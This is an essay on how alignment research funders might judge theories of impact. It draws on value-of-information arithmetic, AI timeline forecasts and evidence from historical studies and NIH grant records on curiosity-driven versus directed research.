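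The numbers in this example are made up. Each project has a true value V, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so about two-thirds of projects fall between −1 and 1. A reviewer can't see V and instead scores the project's impact story. The score is V plus random noise, whose variance is 1 for focused projects and 9 for exploratory ones.

If a focused and an exploratory project both score 2, the reviewer should expect much less from the exploratory one. Half of the variance in focused scores comes from real differences in value (1 out of 1 + 1), so the reviewer should expect half of the score, or 1.0. For exploratory projects, only a tenth of the variance does (1 out of 1 + 9), so the expected value is 0.2. A funder who has to commit all the money at once should choose the focused project, even though exploratory projects in this example are just as valuable on average.

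Now suppose both projects score 0, and the funder can first run a trial at negligible cost. The trial reveals V exactly, and the funder then decides whether to pay 1 for a follow-up that delivers V. Both projects have an expected value of 0, but the score is less informative for the exploratory project, so its remaining variance is 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the focused project.

The funder pays for the follow-up only if V turns out to be above 1. This has a 7.9% chance of happening with the focused project and a 14.6% chance with the exploratory one. When it does happen, the average gain after paying for the follow-up is 0.32 for the focused project and 0.49 for the exploratory one. Multiplying each chance by its gain makes the focused trial worth about 0.025 and the exploratory trial about 0.071. The general formula is

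E[max(V − 1, 0)] = s φ(1/s) − (1 − Φ(1/s)),

where s is the square root of the remaining variance, φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and Φ is the share of the curve below a given point.

The exploratory trial is the better choice because the funder can stop after a bad result. A very bad project then costs no more than a slightly disappointing one, while a very good project is worth much more than a fairly good one. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the trial more valuable.

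However, the exploratory trial is worth more than the focused one only when both projects score below about 0.9. If both score 2 instead of 0, the focused trial is worth 0.28 and the exploratory one 0.11. At a score of 0, the exploratory trial isn't worth running if it takes more than about 7% of the resources the follow-up needs.

A trial also doesn't usually reveal the true value of alignment research, which depends on AI systems that nobody has built yet. If the exploratory trial's result also contains noise with variance 1, the trial is worth only about 0.018, less than a focused trial that reveals V exactly. Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration keeps trials short, but how much they reveal depends on how good the proxy task is.

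### Adding a deadline

Exploratory research may also take longer to produce useful results. Suppose results are worth something only if they arrive before dangerous AI does, and that the focused project's results are certain to arrive in time while the exploratory project's arrive in time with probability p. If, before paying for the follow-up, the funder will learn whether there is enough time, the exploratory trial is worth 0.071p, which equals the focused trial's 0.025 when p is about 35%.

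If a funder has to pay for the follow-up without knowing this, the follow-up has an average benefit of pV and is worth paying for only if pV is above 1. The break-even probability then rises to about 75%, where pV has the same variance as the focused project's value (0.9p² = 0.5). If the focused project might also be late, both figures apply to the ratio of the exploratory project's chance of being in time to the focused project's chance.

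We can turn these percentages into delays if we assume that the yearly risk of dangerous AI arriving is constant. If there is a 50% chance that it arrives within two years, the exploratory project can take at most about ten months longer than the focused one if the funder has to pay without knowing, or three years longer if the funder will know first. If there is a 50% chance that it arrives within 20 years, the limits are about eight and a half years and 30 years. The 20-odd years between Maxwell's theory and Hertz's experiment would be far too long on the two-year timeline, but might be acceptable on the 20-year one if the funder will know first.

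The yearly risk is unlikely to be constant, though, and a funder should consider every date on which dangerous AI might arrive, not just the most likely one. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it arrives within two years and a 50% chance that it takes more than 20 should still give a ten-year project about a 50% chance of finishing in time. That is enough under the 35% rule but not the 75% rule.

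### Short timelines and AI researchers

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. Roughly, a company with such AI would rather rely on it entirely than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. If the arrival of that AI is the deadline, an exploratory project that delivers at the end of 2027 also has a 35–65% chance of being in time, which again may satisfy the 35% rule but not the 75% one.

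But these forecasts change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would value above all their human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. A funder using these forecasts to choose between three-year projects could have changed its mind twice in a year, before any project had finished. The forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI development, but Lifland and colleagues want companies to slow it. If companies do, research that takes longer becomes more valuable again.

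The main reason for November's change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

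If AI is doing this much research, it might also shorten the wait for exploratory alignment results. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates that Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast, though she considers the figure very uncertain. Progress in AI depends on computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling overall progress means finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten.

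On this estimate, ten times as much labour only doubles the rate of progress. Theoretical alignment research needs few experiments, so it might gain more from extra labour than AI development does. But it is less well defined than the tasks on which METR measured progress, and it may depend more on noticing which question to ask. Kwa, another METR researcher, discussed AI's effect on Anthropic's staff, and one commenter on that discussion reported testing product ideas much more cheaply than before but finding good ones about as often. Another calculated that if half of the work is not coding and AI can't speed that half up, even instant coding would at most double the output.

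Tests that need fewer resources would still help exploratory research, because an exploratory trial is worth running only if it takes a small fraction of the resources needed for the follow-up. But AI that speeds up alignment research can also bring dangerous AI closer. If the yearly risk of dangerous AI arriving is constant, halving both the exploratory project's extra delay and the expected time until dangerous AI leaves the project no better off. Exploratory projects gain only if AI speeds them up more than it speeds up capabilities research, and METR's estimate covers only capabilities.

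## Tracing inventions back to the research behind them

Another way to judge impact stories is to take an invention that people use and trace it back to the research it depended on. Historians have done this for many single inventions, and since the 1960s a few teams have tried to do it systematically. The three inventions below have unusually clear histories. In two of them the original researchers had no idea of the eventual use, and in the third a manager had the use in mind from the beginning.

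### Number theory and secret messages

In 1640 Pierre de Fermat, a French lawyer and amateur mathematician, wrote to a friend about a pattern in the remainders you get when you divide powers of a number by a prime. He had been studying perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors (6 is 1 + 2 + 3). Leonhard Euler, who like Fermat was interested in the numbers themselves, published a more general theorem in 1763.

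The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy still saw no practical use for this work in 1940. In *A Mathematician's Apology*, he wrote that nobody had found a "warlike purpose" for number theory or relativity, and that nobody was likely to for many years. But people found a military use for relativity within five years, and for number theory in the 1970s.

Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which was awkward for armies and nearly impossible for strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed that people could publish one key for locking messages and keep another for unlocking them. They didn't have a complete system for doing this, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one in 1977, after many failed attempts. With very small numbers, it works like this:

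1. The recipient picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3.
2. The sender turns the message into a number, say 4, and raises it to the published exponent, which gives 64. Dividing 64 by 33 leaves a remainder of 31, and the sender transmits that.
3. The recipient raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, and divides by 33 again. The remainder is 4, the original message.

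Euler's theorem guarantees that the last step recovers the message. Anyone who knows the two primes can work out the private exponent, but an eavesdropper sees only their product. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, finding them from the product takes far too much computing.

The theorem was then 214 years old, and the people who used it were trying to solve a practical problem. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same system in 1973, soon after a colleague described the problem to him, but GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. Two groups found the answer independently within four years, which suggests that the main thing missing before the 1970s was the question. But Cocks could answer it quickly only because he had studied a theory that earlier mathematicians developed without any such question in mind.

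### Hot springs and copying DNA

Thomas Brock, a microbiologist at Indiana University, began working in Yellowstone National Park in the mid-1960s because he wanted to know how microbes live in nature. He found bacteria in water hotter than most biologists thought bacteria could survive. In 1966 he and an undergraduate, Hudson Freeze, took samples from a hot spring and grew a new species at about 70°C. They named it *Thermus aquaticus* in 1969, and Brock gave samples of it to a public collection. In 1976 Alice Chien, David Edgar and John Trela purified the enzyme the bacterium uses to copy its DNA.

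In 1983, Kary Mullis, who worked for the biotechnology company Cetus, thought of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Heat separates the two strands, short pieces of DNA attach to them as the mixture cools, and an enzyme builds the missing halves. Each round doubles the number of copies, so 30 rounds can turn one molecule into about a billion.

Cetus first used an enzyme from a common gut bacterium. Heat destroyed the enzyme, so someone had to add more in every round. The company's scientists then switched to the enzyme from Brock's bacterium, which survives the heat, so a machine could run all the rounds unattended. They published the improved method in 1988, about 22 years after Brock and Freeze collected their samples.

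In 1966, Brock could have written a vague impact story, perhaps that heat-resistant enzymes might be useful in industry, but he couldn't have mentioned PCR. A funder who wanted every step from the research to its use would therefore have had to turn him down, though one who asked only for a plausible use might have supported him.

It's less clear how much the world would have lost without Brock's work. PCR worked without *Thermus aquaticus*, though laboriously, and Cetus could have searched for a heat-resistant enzyme once it knew it needed one. Brock, working out of curiosity, saved the company that search, which might have taken months or years.

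### The transistor

In 1936 Mervin Kelly, the director of research at Bell Telephone Laboratories, told a new recruit, William Shockley, that he hoped electronic switches would one day replace the mechanical relays that connected calls in telephone exchanges. The relays were slow and wore out.

In 1945 Kelly set up a group to study the physics of solids, with Shockley as one of its leaders. Shockley designed an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a thin layer of semiconductor. His calculations showed that it should work, but it didn't. In 1946 John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field, and the group put the amplifier aside to study surfaces. That research led Bardeen and Walter Brattain to a working transistor in December 1947.

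Kelly's impact story came true, but slowly. Bell's first large electronic exchange opened in 1965, 29 years after Kelly's conversation with Shockley, and by then people had been using transistors in hearing aids and radios for more than a decade. Bell could wait because it belonged to a telephone monopoly with a dependable income.

The story also lacked a crucial step, because nobody at Bell knew that trapped electrons would be a problem until the first design failed. The group relied on a quantum theory of solids that physicists had developed in the 1920s and 1930s without thinking about telephone exchanges.

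### Twenty weapons

Either side can find cases like these, so researchers began to count them. The US military departments had spent about $10 billion on scientific and technological research between 1945 and 1963, and the Department of Defense wanted to know what it had got for the money. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson summarised the resulting study in *Project Hindsight* (1967), an article in *Science*. Isenson, an army colonel who directed the study, also wrote its final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), for the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering.

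Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of equipment, including nuclear missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Where they could, they compared each one with an older system that did the same job. They listed the new science and technology in the newer equipment, then interviewed people and searched files until they reached whoever had the original idea. They counted "events", short periods of work in which someone had a new idea and showed that it was feasible.

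The teams documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. In 98% of the science events, the scientist was mainly responding to a known problem. Sherwin and Isenson classed only 0.3% of all events, or about two of the 710, as undirected science, meaning research done purely to extend knowledge.

This is the best historical evidence for asking researchers what their work is for, but the final report also contains some evidence for the critics. The military started developing at least three of the systems after being assured that the necessary science and technology already existed, but the dates of the events show that they didn't. For the Minuteman II missile, about 60% of the events came after development had begun. So even planners with a very specific goal couldn't predict what research they would need.

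In at least four other cases, researchers who disagreed with their colleagues about an approach had to leave and find money elsewhere, and their ideas later became the dominant technology. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering thought reasonable tests of cost-effectiveness would probably have stopped all of these projects. It recommended keeping several sources of funding for every field and letting laboratory managers spend some money at their discretion. In a sample of events, researchers had typically started work within a few days of having the idea, which leaves little time to review a proposal.

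The 0.3% figure also depends heavily on the rules for counting. The teams traced technology back only as far as the development of the older system or, if that system hadn't used the technology, to about 1945. They accepted some science from as early as 1935. These limits excluded Maxwell's equations, even though radar depends on them. Fewer than 16% of the technology events drew on science done after 1935. The rest used nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation.

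Every event also had the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a better way of welding aluminium. Isenson defended this by arguing that a transistor is little use in a missile's computer if the other components are too bulky. That's true, but unlike the welding method, the transistor also made cheap radios and computers possible.

The final report warns against drawing conclusions about the long-term value of undirected science, because many important discoveries fell outside the period it studied. Directed basic research was typically used in a weapon after about nine years, while some undirected research took 20 or more. A study that looks back about 20 years will therefore find most of the directed research but miss much of the undirected research.

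### Five civilian innovations

The National Science Foundation, which mainly funds basic research, paid for a study that looked back much further. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memories), and matrix isolation, a way of trapping molecules in a frozen gas to study them. Some of the histories go back to the 1850s. The ferrites history runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to computer memories in the early 1950s.

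About 70% of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, which scientists did to gain knowledge without special regard for its application. Another 20% were research for a specific application, and 10% were development. These figures look like the opposite of Hindsight's result.

The time window explains part of the difference. About 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If the researchers had ignored everything older than 20 years, 21 non-mission, about 12 mission-oriented and 10 development events would remain out of every 100, assuming all the development work was more recent. Non-mission research would then make up about half of the total, down from 70%.

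But half is still far more than 0.3%, so the choice of inventions and events must matter too. Hindsight's teams mostly studied improvements to existing weapons, and they didn't count any science that the old and new versions shared. TRACES covers new products and ends each history when the product first appears, so it leaves out the engineering that usually follows. Many of Hindsight's events came from that later engineering.

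The two studies also distinguished curiosity-driven research from purposeful research in different ways. A physicist might study magnetic materials because engineers need better ones, but have no particular device in mind. Hindsight's teams would probably have called this directed research, because it addressed a general problem. The TRACES researchers could have called it non-mission, because it had no specific application. Each sponsor got a result that suited it, which could happen without anyone being dishonest.

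### Ten advances in medicine

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, American medical researchers, used a third method in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked doctors to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of consultants, they picked 529 articles they judged essential to those advances. They classed 41% of the articles as reporting work that wasn't aimed at a clinical problem, and 62% as basic research.

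The second figure is higher because they counted any study of the mechanism behind an effect as basic research, even if its authors had patients in mind. So at least 21% of the articles (62 minus 41) reported basic research with a clinical aim.

People who wanted more money for basic research often cited these figures. In Britain, basic research rose from 42% to 61% of civil research spending by the government's research councils between 1991/92 and 1998/99, though it would be hard to show that Comroe and Dripps caused this. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, therefore tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the original, as Comroe and Dripps had reported it, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

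Grant and colleagues then tried a different method, asking experts to choose five important advances in the care of newborns and searching publication databases for the research behind them. Between 2% and 21% of that research was basic, with a lag of about 17 years. They warned against reading too much into this result, and it doesn't directly refute the earlier figures, which come from a different branch of medicine. Given the 17-year lag, the search, like Hindsight, may also have missed older science.

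The failure to repeat the method is more damaging than the lower percentages. If another team can't use the same rules to produce a list of key articles, the 41% may partly reflect who chose them. Hindsight's method was more repeatable. When two of its teams studied the same torpedo separately, the longer list included about 90% of the events on the shorter one, and funding sources and other proportions were much the same. But even a repeatable count omits the science that its rules exclude.

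### Pasteur's quadrant

The articles that were both basic and clinically aimed count against the view that researchers must choose between curiosity and usefulness. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes argued against placing all research on a single line from basic to applied. He asked separately whether researchers are looking for fundamental understanding and whether they have a use in mind.

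| | No use in mind | Use in mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeking fundamental understanding** | Niels Bohr's work on the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
| **Not seeking it** | Patient collecting of facts, as for a guide to birds | Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting |

In 1856 a manufacturer in Lille asked Pasteur why some of his beetroot alcohol was spoiling. Pasteur's work on problems like this helped to show that living microbes cause fermentation, which changed biology as well as brewing. Bardeen's work on surfaces also addressed a practical problem while advancing scientific understanding. Hindsight's supporters could therefore count it as a success for directed research, and their opponents as one for basic science.

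Pasteur's example weakens the critics' case, because it shows that caring about a use doesn't stop people from doing deep research. But it helps defenders of impact stories less than it might seem to. Pasteur knew which problem he wanted to help with, but he couldn't have listed the steps that led from spoiled alcohol to a new theory of fermentation. He could have given a funder a good answer about the problem, but only a guess about the whole route.

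Most alignment researchers who do basic work already have a use in mind. MIRI, for example, says that developers need better concepts of agency. Stokes's argument suggests that funders can reasonably ask researchers to name a use, but have little reason to ask for a detailed route to it. However, he too illustrates his argument with successes.

### The research that led nowhere

Like Flexner's examples, every invention in these studies is a success, so the studies can't show how often curiosity-driven research leads to a useful invention. To work that out, you have to know how much research of each kind people did.

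In TRACES, for instance, 70% of the events were non-mission research. If half of all research at the time was non-mission, then non-mission research was more than twice as likely as other research to contribute. If 90% was non-mission, it was only about a quarter as likely. The 70% figure is compatible with either conclusion. Studies of grants can do better because they include projects that failed.

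Hindsight's final report admits that the study had no comparison group, partly because failures are hard to define. The Navaho missile never entered service, so a reviewer who checked it against its stated goal would have called it a failure, yet the programme was one of the most productive sources of technology for other weapons. Failure is just as hard to define in curiosity-driven work. Someone counting useless research in 1940 would have included number theory, which later proved useful.

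Tracing also shows only that an invention used a piece of research, not that the invention needed it. In June 1948 two physicists working in Paris, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, built a transistor without knowing about the one at Bell Labs. If the Bell group had never existed, transistors would probably have arrived only slightly later.

The measured lags have a similar bias, since they include only research that has already proved useful. Hindsight's teams also couldn't find lags much longer than their window. Still, the evidence consistently suggests that curiosity-driven research takes longer to become useful. Non-mission events in TRACES were most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Only about 15% of them happened in the last ten years before it, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented events, a difference that matters most to a funder with a short deadline.

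## Studies of grants, patents and reviewers

Funding agencies keep records of grants that failed as well as those that succeeded. Economists have used these records to study which kinds of grant prove useful, whether scientists do better with more freedom, and how well reviewers predict which proposals will succeed. Most of these studies concern the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life sciences research.

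### Whether aiming at a disease helps

Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, looked for patents connected to 365,380 grants, almost every grant NIH made between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% of the grants produced a patent directly, but companies' patents cited research from 31% of them. Counting only patents on approved drugs, the figures were below 1% and about 5%.

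They then compared basic with applied grants. Companies' patents cited research from 35% of grants whose abstracts mentioned a disease, and from 30% of other grants. Mentioning humans in the abstract made almost no difference. Grants that answered an NIH call for work on a particular problem did about as well as grants for topics researchers proposed themselves, though the requested work had slightly more links to approved drugs. Research that wasn't aimed at a disease took longer to contribute to drugs, but went on contributing for longer.

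These findings give little support to either side of the argument about impact stories. Requested work should have done clearly better if funders were good at choosing useful topics, and basic grants should have done better if curiosity were the better guide, as Flexner believed. Li and colleagues found little evidence of either.

The comparison probably makes the two groups look more alike than they were, because a single disease term was enough to count a grant as aimed at a disease. A grant for yeast research motivated by curiosity would have counted if the biologist mentioned cancer to please the reviewers. NIH also asks reviewers to judge the significance of every proposal, so all of these projects came with some argument for their importance, and the study can't show how projects without one would have done.

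Patent citations are also an imperfect record of influence. Applicants cite papers for legal reasons, and Li and colleagues gave a grant no credit if its papers influenced only other papers that a patent then cited. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) counted these longer chains. They treated a paper cited by a patent as one step from the patent, a paper cited by that paper as two steps away, and so on. According to *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, they found that 61% of patents link back to a research article and 80% of cited articles link forward to a patent.

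The linked papers were typically two to four steps from the nearest patent. To write an accurate impact story for one of them, its authors would have had to predict other people's papers. Polanyi described the same difficulty with his jigsaw puzzle. The 80% figure doesn't mean that four-fifths of research is useful, since a long enough chain of citations can connect almost anything.

A funder might do better to look for good science and let others find uses for it. *Science quality and the value of inventions* (Poege et al., 2019) found that, across scientific disciplines, patents were far more likely to cite highly cited papers than other papers, and that patents building directly on science were more valuable when that science was highly cited. However, citations accumulate only after the work is finished, and they measure popularity as well as quality.

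### Scientists with more freedom

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it, and it worked. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the research in 2007.

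Capecchi believed that his funding would have ended if he had failed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large US charity, tries to remove the fear of losing funding after a failure. It chooses people instead of projects, supports them for about five years at a time, and lets them change direction. The first review is lenient, and anyone who loses support gets two more years of funding while they look for other sources. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a project the applicant has described in advance.

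Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who needed grants from elsewhere. They dropped scientists who had no good counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who had most resembled the HHMI investigators beforehand.

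By their preferred estimate, HHMI support raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and nearly doubled the number that ranked in the top 1% by citations for their year. The HHMI investigators also changed topics more, and published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that HHMI investigators were taking bigger risks, because if the jury had merely picked better scientists, those scientists shouldn't have had more failures. I don't find this entirely convincing. Someone who publishes 39% more papers will probably publish more bad ones, and a 35% rise in flops is about what you'd expect if the share of bad papers had stayed the same. The rise in hits is harder to explain this way, because it was much larger than the rise in papers.

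The bigger problem is that HHMI picks its investigators carefully. Universities nominate them, and a jury then studies their records and plans. Azoulay and colleagues matched the two groups on publications, funding, sex and career stage, but had no data on the candidates HHMI had narrowly rejected. The jury may have picked some scientists because it noticed they were about to do something remarkable. HHMI investigators also had more money, and didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists.

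Even if HHMI support did cause the hits, the programme differs from NIH in several ways. Its longer funding or detailed feedback may have mattered more than researchers not having to describe a project.

HHMI also judges investigators by their results, but it mostly waits until they have some to show. About 16% of investigators lost their support at the first review, and 28% of the remainder lost it at the second. A scientist's recent achievements predicted the outcome of the second review but not the first. An alignment funder could copy this approach only if it had time to wait, because the HHMI investigators' output didn't pull ahead until four or five years after their appointment.

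### What reviewers can predict

Requiring a theory of impact is only useful if reviewers can tell a good theory from a bad one. Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether NIH reviewers can pick good proposals, using 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. Each grant had a score from 0 (best) to 100 that ranked it against other applications. Li and Agha compared grants in the same field and year whose applicants had similar publications, past funding and institutions.

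A review score about ten points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* also reports 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. The economist Lars Lefgren told the magazine that reviewers "do on average have a clue". They learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from the applicants' CVs, which is a good reason to make people write down their plans.

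NIH reviewers consider a project's significance, but also its methods, its originality, the investigator's skill and the quality of the laboratory. The useful information in their reviews may have come mainly from assessing the methods, so the reviews are a weaker reason to make alignment researchers write theories of impact.

The scores were also poor at predicting how any particular grant would do. When other researchers reanalysed the grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in output. This is compatible with the original result, because a score one point worse went with about ten fewer citations in the reanalysis, which is small compared with the differences between grants. In Li and Agha's data, the median grant had 116 citations and the average was 291, because a few grants had thousands. Even a weak signal helps an agency that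 makes thousands of grants, but a funder that makes 20 may hardly notice the benefit.

Li and Agha could study only funded grants, so they couldn't check whether NIH had rejected any brilliant projects. They did find a hint that it had. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, which would normally have meant rejection, but NIH staff funded them anyway. Those grants did better than their scores suggested. The staff may have been good at spotting exceptions, though they made very few.

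Citation counts may also overstate how well reviewers choose projects. The people who score proposals in a field often later cite the resulting papers, so a fashionable project can get both high scores and many citations. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan tried to measure novelty by looking for unusual combinations among the journals each paper cited. According to the American Society for Cell Biology (ASCB), they concluded that a paper's home field and the standard citation measures are both biased against novel research. Novel papers often take longer to win recognition, so citation counts taken after a few years tend to undervalue them. Li and Agha stopped counting in 2013, only five years after the last grants in their study.

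### Novel ideas and risky ones

The best-known experiment on reviewers is by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. A US medical school asked for short proposals on hormone-related diseases and received 150. Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers and randomly assigned each 15 proposals, with the applicants' names removed. The reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on "disease care, patients, or research", so they were judging something close to a theory of impact.

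Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The gap between the closest and most distant reviewers was about one point. Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, we can be fairly confident that their expertise caused the gap. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws.

This goes against Weinberg's worry that experts share their field's enthusiasms and will be too kind to it. But NIH reviewers know who the applicants are, and an earlier study by Li found that they favoured researchers close to them. Either way, the choice of reviewer matters a lot. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the proposals using only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150.

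People often cite the experiment for its other finding, that reviewers penalise novelty. The team measured each proposal's novelty by checking which pairs of its standard medical keywords had never appeared together in a published paper. The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower on a ten-point scale than the least novel. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth, while a little novelty raised scores.

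This result is much less secure than the one about expertise, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. The estimate comes from only 689 of the 2,130 reviews, covering at most 72 proposals, and it depends on adjustments for topic, length, number of references and the applicant's record. Without adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points, small enough to be due to chance. Because adding adjustments generally made the estimate larger, Boudreau and colleagues argue that a hidden factor is unlikely to explain it, but they made a lot of adjustments for so few proposals. They also admit that very novel proposals may actually be worse on average.

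A later and much larger study complicates earlier findings. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined which of 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015 NIH had renewed. They compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on each of four indicators of risk.

| Sign of risk | Fall in the renewal rate |
|---|---|
| A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points |
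| Papers that later researchers cite without citing the work before them | 11.1 points |
| Topics that were new to the researcher | 6.9 points |
| Topics that other NIH grantees in the field weren't studying | 4.0 points |

The riskiest grants by the second measure were about a quarter less likely to be renewed than the safest. But grants for *novel* research were more likely to be renewed, the opposite of what Boudreau and colleagues found.

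Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that novelty and risk aren't the same. The idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers was very new, but it was fairly easy to test. The two studies also looked at different stages of research. Boudreau's reviewers saw untested ideas, while NIH reviewers deciding on a renewal could see what the first grant had produced. Reviewers may welcome a new idea once there is some evidence for it, but that doesn't help a researcher who needs money to get that evidence.

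Azoulay and Greenblatt didn't run an experiment, and they inferred risk from the papers a grant produced, not from the proposal. They also left out grants that produced no papers, so the worst failures are missing. But they could study only projects that had already won funding once, and they think the penalty is probably larger for a first application.

Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty for risk was larger for new investigators and tended to be larger for novel research. Some penalty may be sensible, since risky projects fail more often, but funders know least about these cases and so have most to learn from trying them. When NIH renewed risky grants, patents cited the resulting papers more often than they cited papers from safer grants. This suggests that the bar for risky projects was too high, although nobody knows how the projects NIH turned down would have done.

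Part of the penalty may come from averaging reviewers' scores, which Stanley and Lehman criticised. A proposal with scores of 9, 9 and 3 loses to one with three scores of 7.5. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) note in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings.

A stronger test would need NIH's cooperation, because outsiders can't see rejected applications. Azoulay (2023) proposed that NIH open its records for this purpose and run randomised trials of different ways to review grants.

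### What carries over to alignment

The finding about reviewers and risk probably applies to alignment too. Nothing in it seems specific to biology, and alignment has many new investigators, the group that faced the sharpest penalty at NIH. It is also hard to keep applicants anonymous in a small field, because reviewers will often recognise a project from its description. Evaluators' individual quirks are also less likely to cancel out when a funder has few of them reviewing grants.

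I'm less sure that alignment reviewers can predict success as well as NIH reviewers, whose predictions are weak. Biologists broadly agree on what makes a good experiment, and they have seen many earlier projects succeed or fail. Alignment researchers have no such agreement, so two reviewers may score the same theory of impact very differently even if both are careful.

The evidence on payoffs is the least applicable to alignment, which has no equivalent of a patent that regulators link to a working drug. The nearest equivalent might be a technique that AI companies adopt, but companies also adopt techniques that make their models more capable. If a study measured success by adoption or citations, some of the research that safety funders most want to avoid would score highest.

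This also changes how a funder should read the HHMI result. Suppose freedom doubles the number of hits, and each harmful hit does three times as much harm as a helpful one does good. If one hit in ten is harmful, ten hits are worth 9 − 3 = 6, so doubling them is a gain. If three in ten are harmful, ten hits are worth 7 − 9 = −2, so doubling them makes things worse. The break-even point is one in four. Flops matter less, because the main loss from a paper nobody uses is the time and money spent on it.

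The alignment field may be too small to repeat these studies. The rates for disease-related and other NIH grants were 35% and 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the 5% significance level, a study would need about 1,400 projects in each group. For a gap between 50% and 30%, it would need about 90 in each group, but someone would still have to decide which projects had succeeded.

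## What happened when funders and conferences required impact statements

Other funders and conferences asked researchers how their work would help people before alignment funders did. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has asked its applicants since 1997. Britain's research councils asked for about a decade and then stopped, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required impact statements from authors for a single year. None of them exempted a random group of researchers for comparison, so it is hard to say how the requirements changed the research itself. But people have read thousands of the statements and interviewed some of the researchers who had to write them.

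All three bodies asked about effects on society in general, whereas an alignment funder asks how a project would reduce one particular risk. A physicist can satisfy NSF by promising a summer workshop for teachers, whatever the experiment finds. The same workshop would not strengthen a grant application for research on detecting lying in language models.

### Broader Impacts

In 1997 NSF replaced its four review criteria with two, Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts. Intellectual Merit is a proposal's potential to advance knowledge. NSF now defines Broader Impacts as a proposal's potential to "benefit society and contribute to the achievement of specific, desired societal outcomes".

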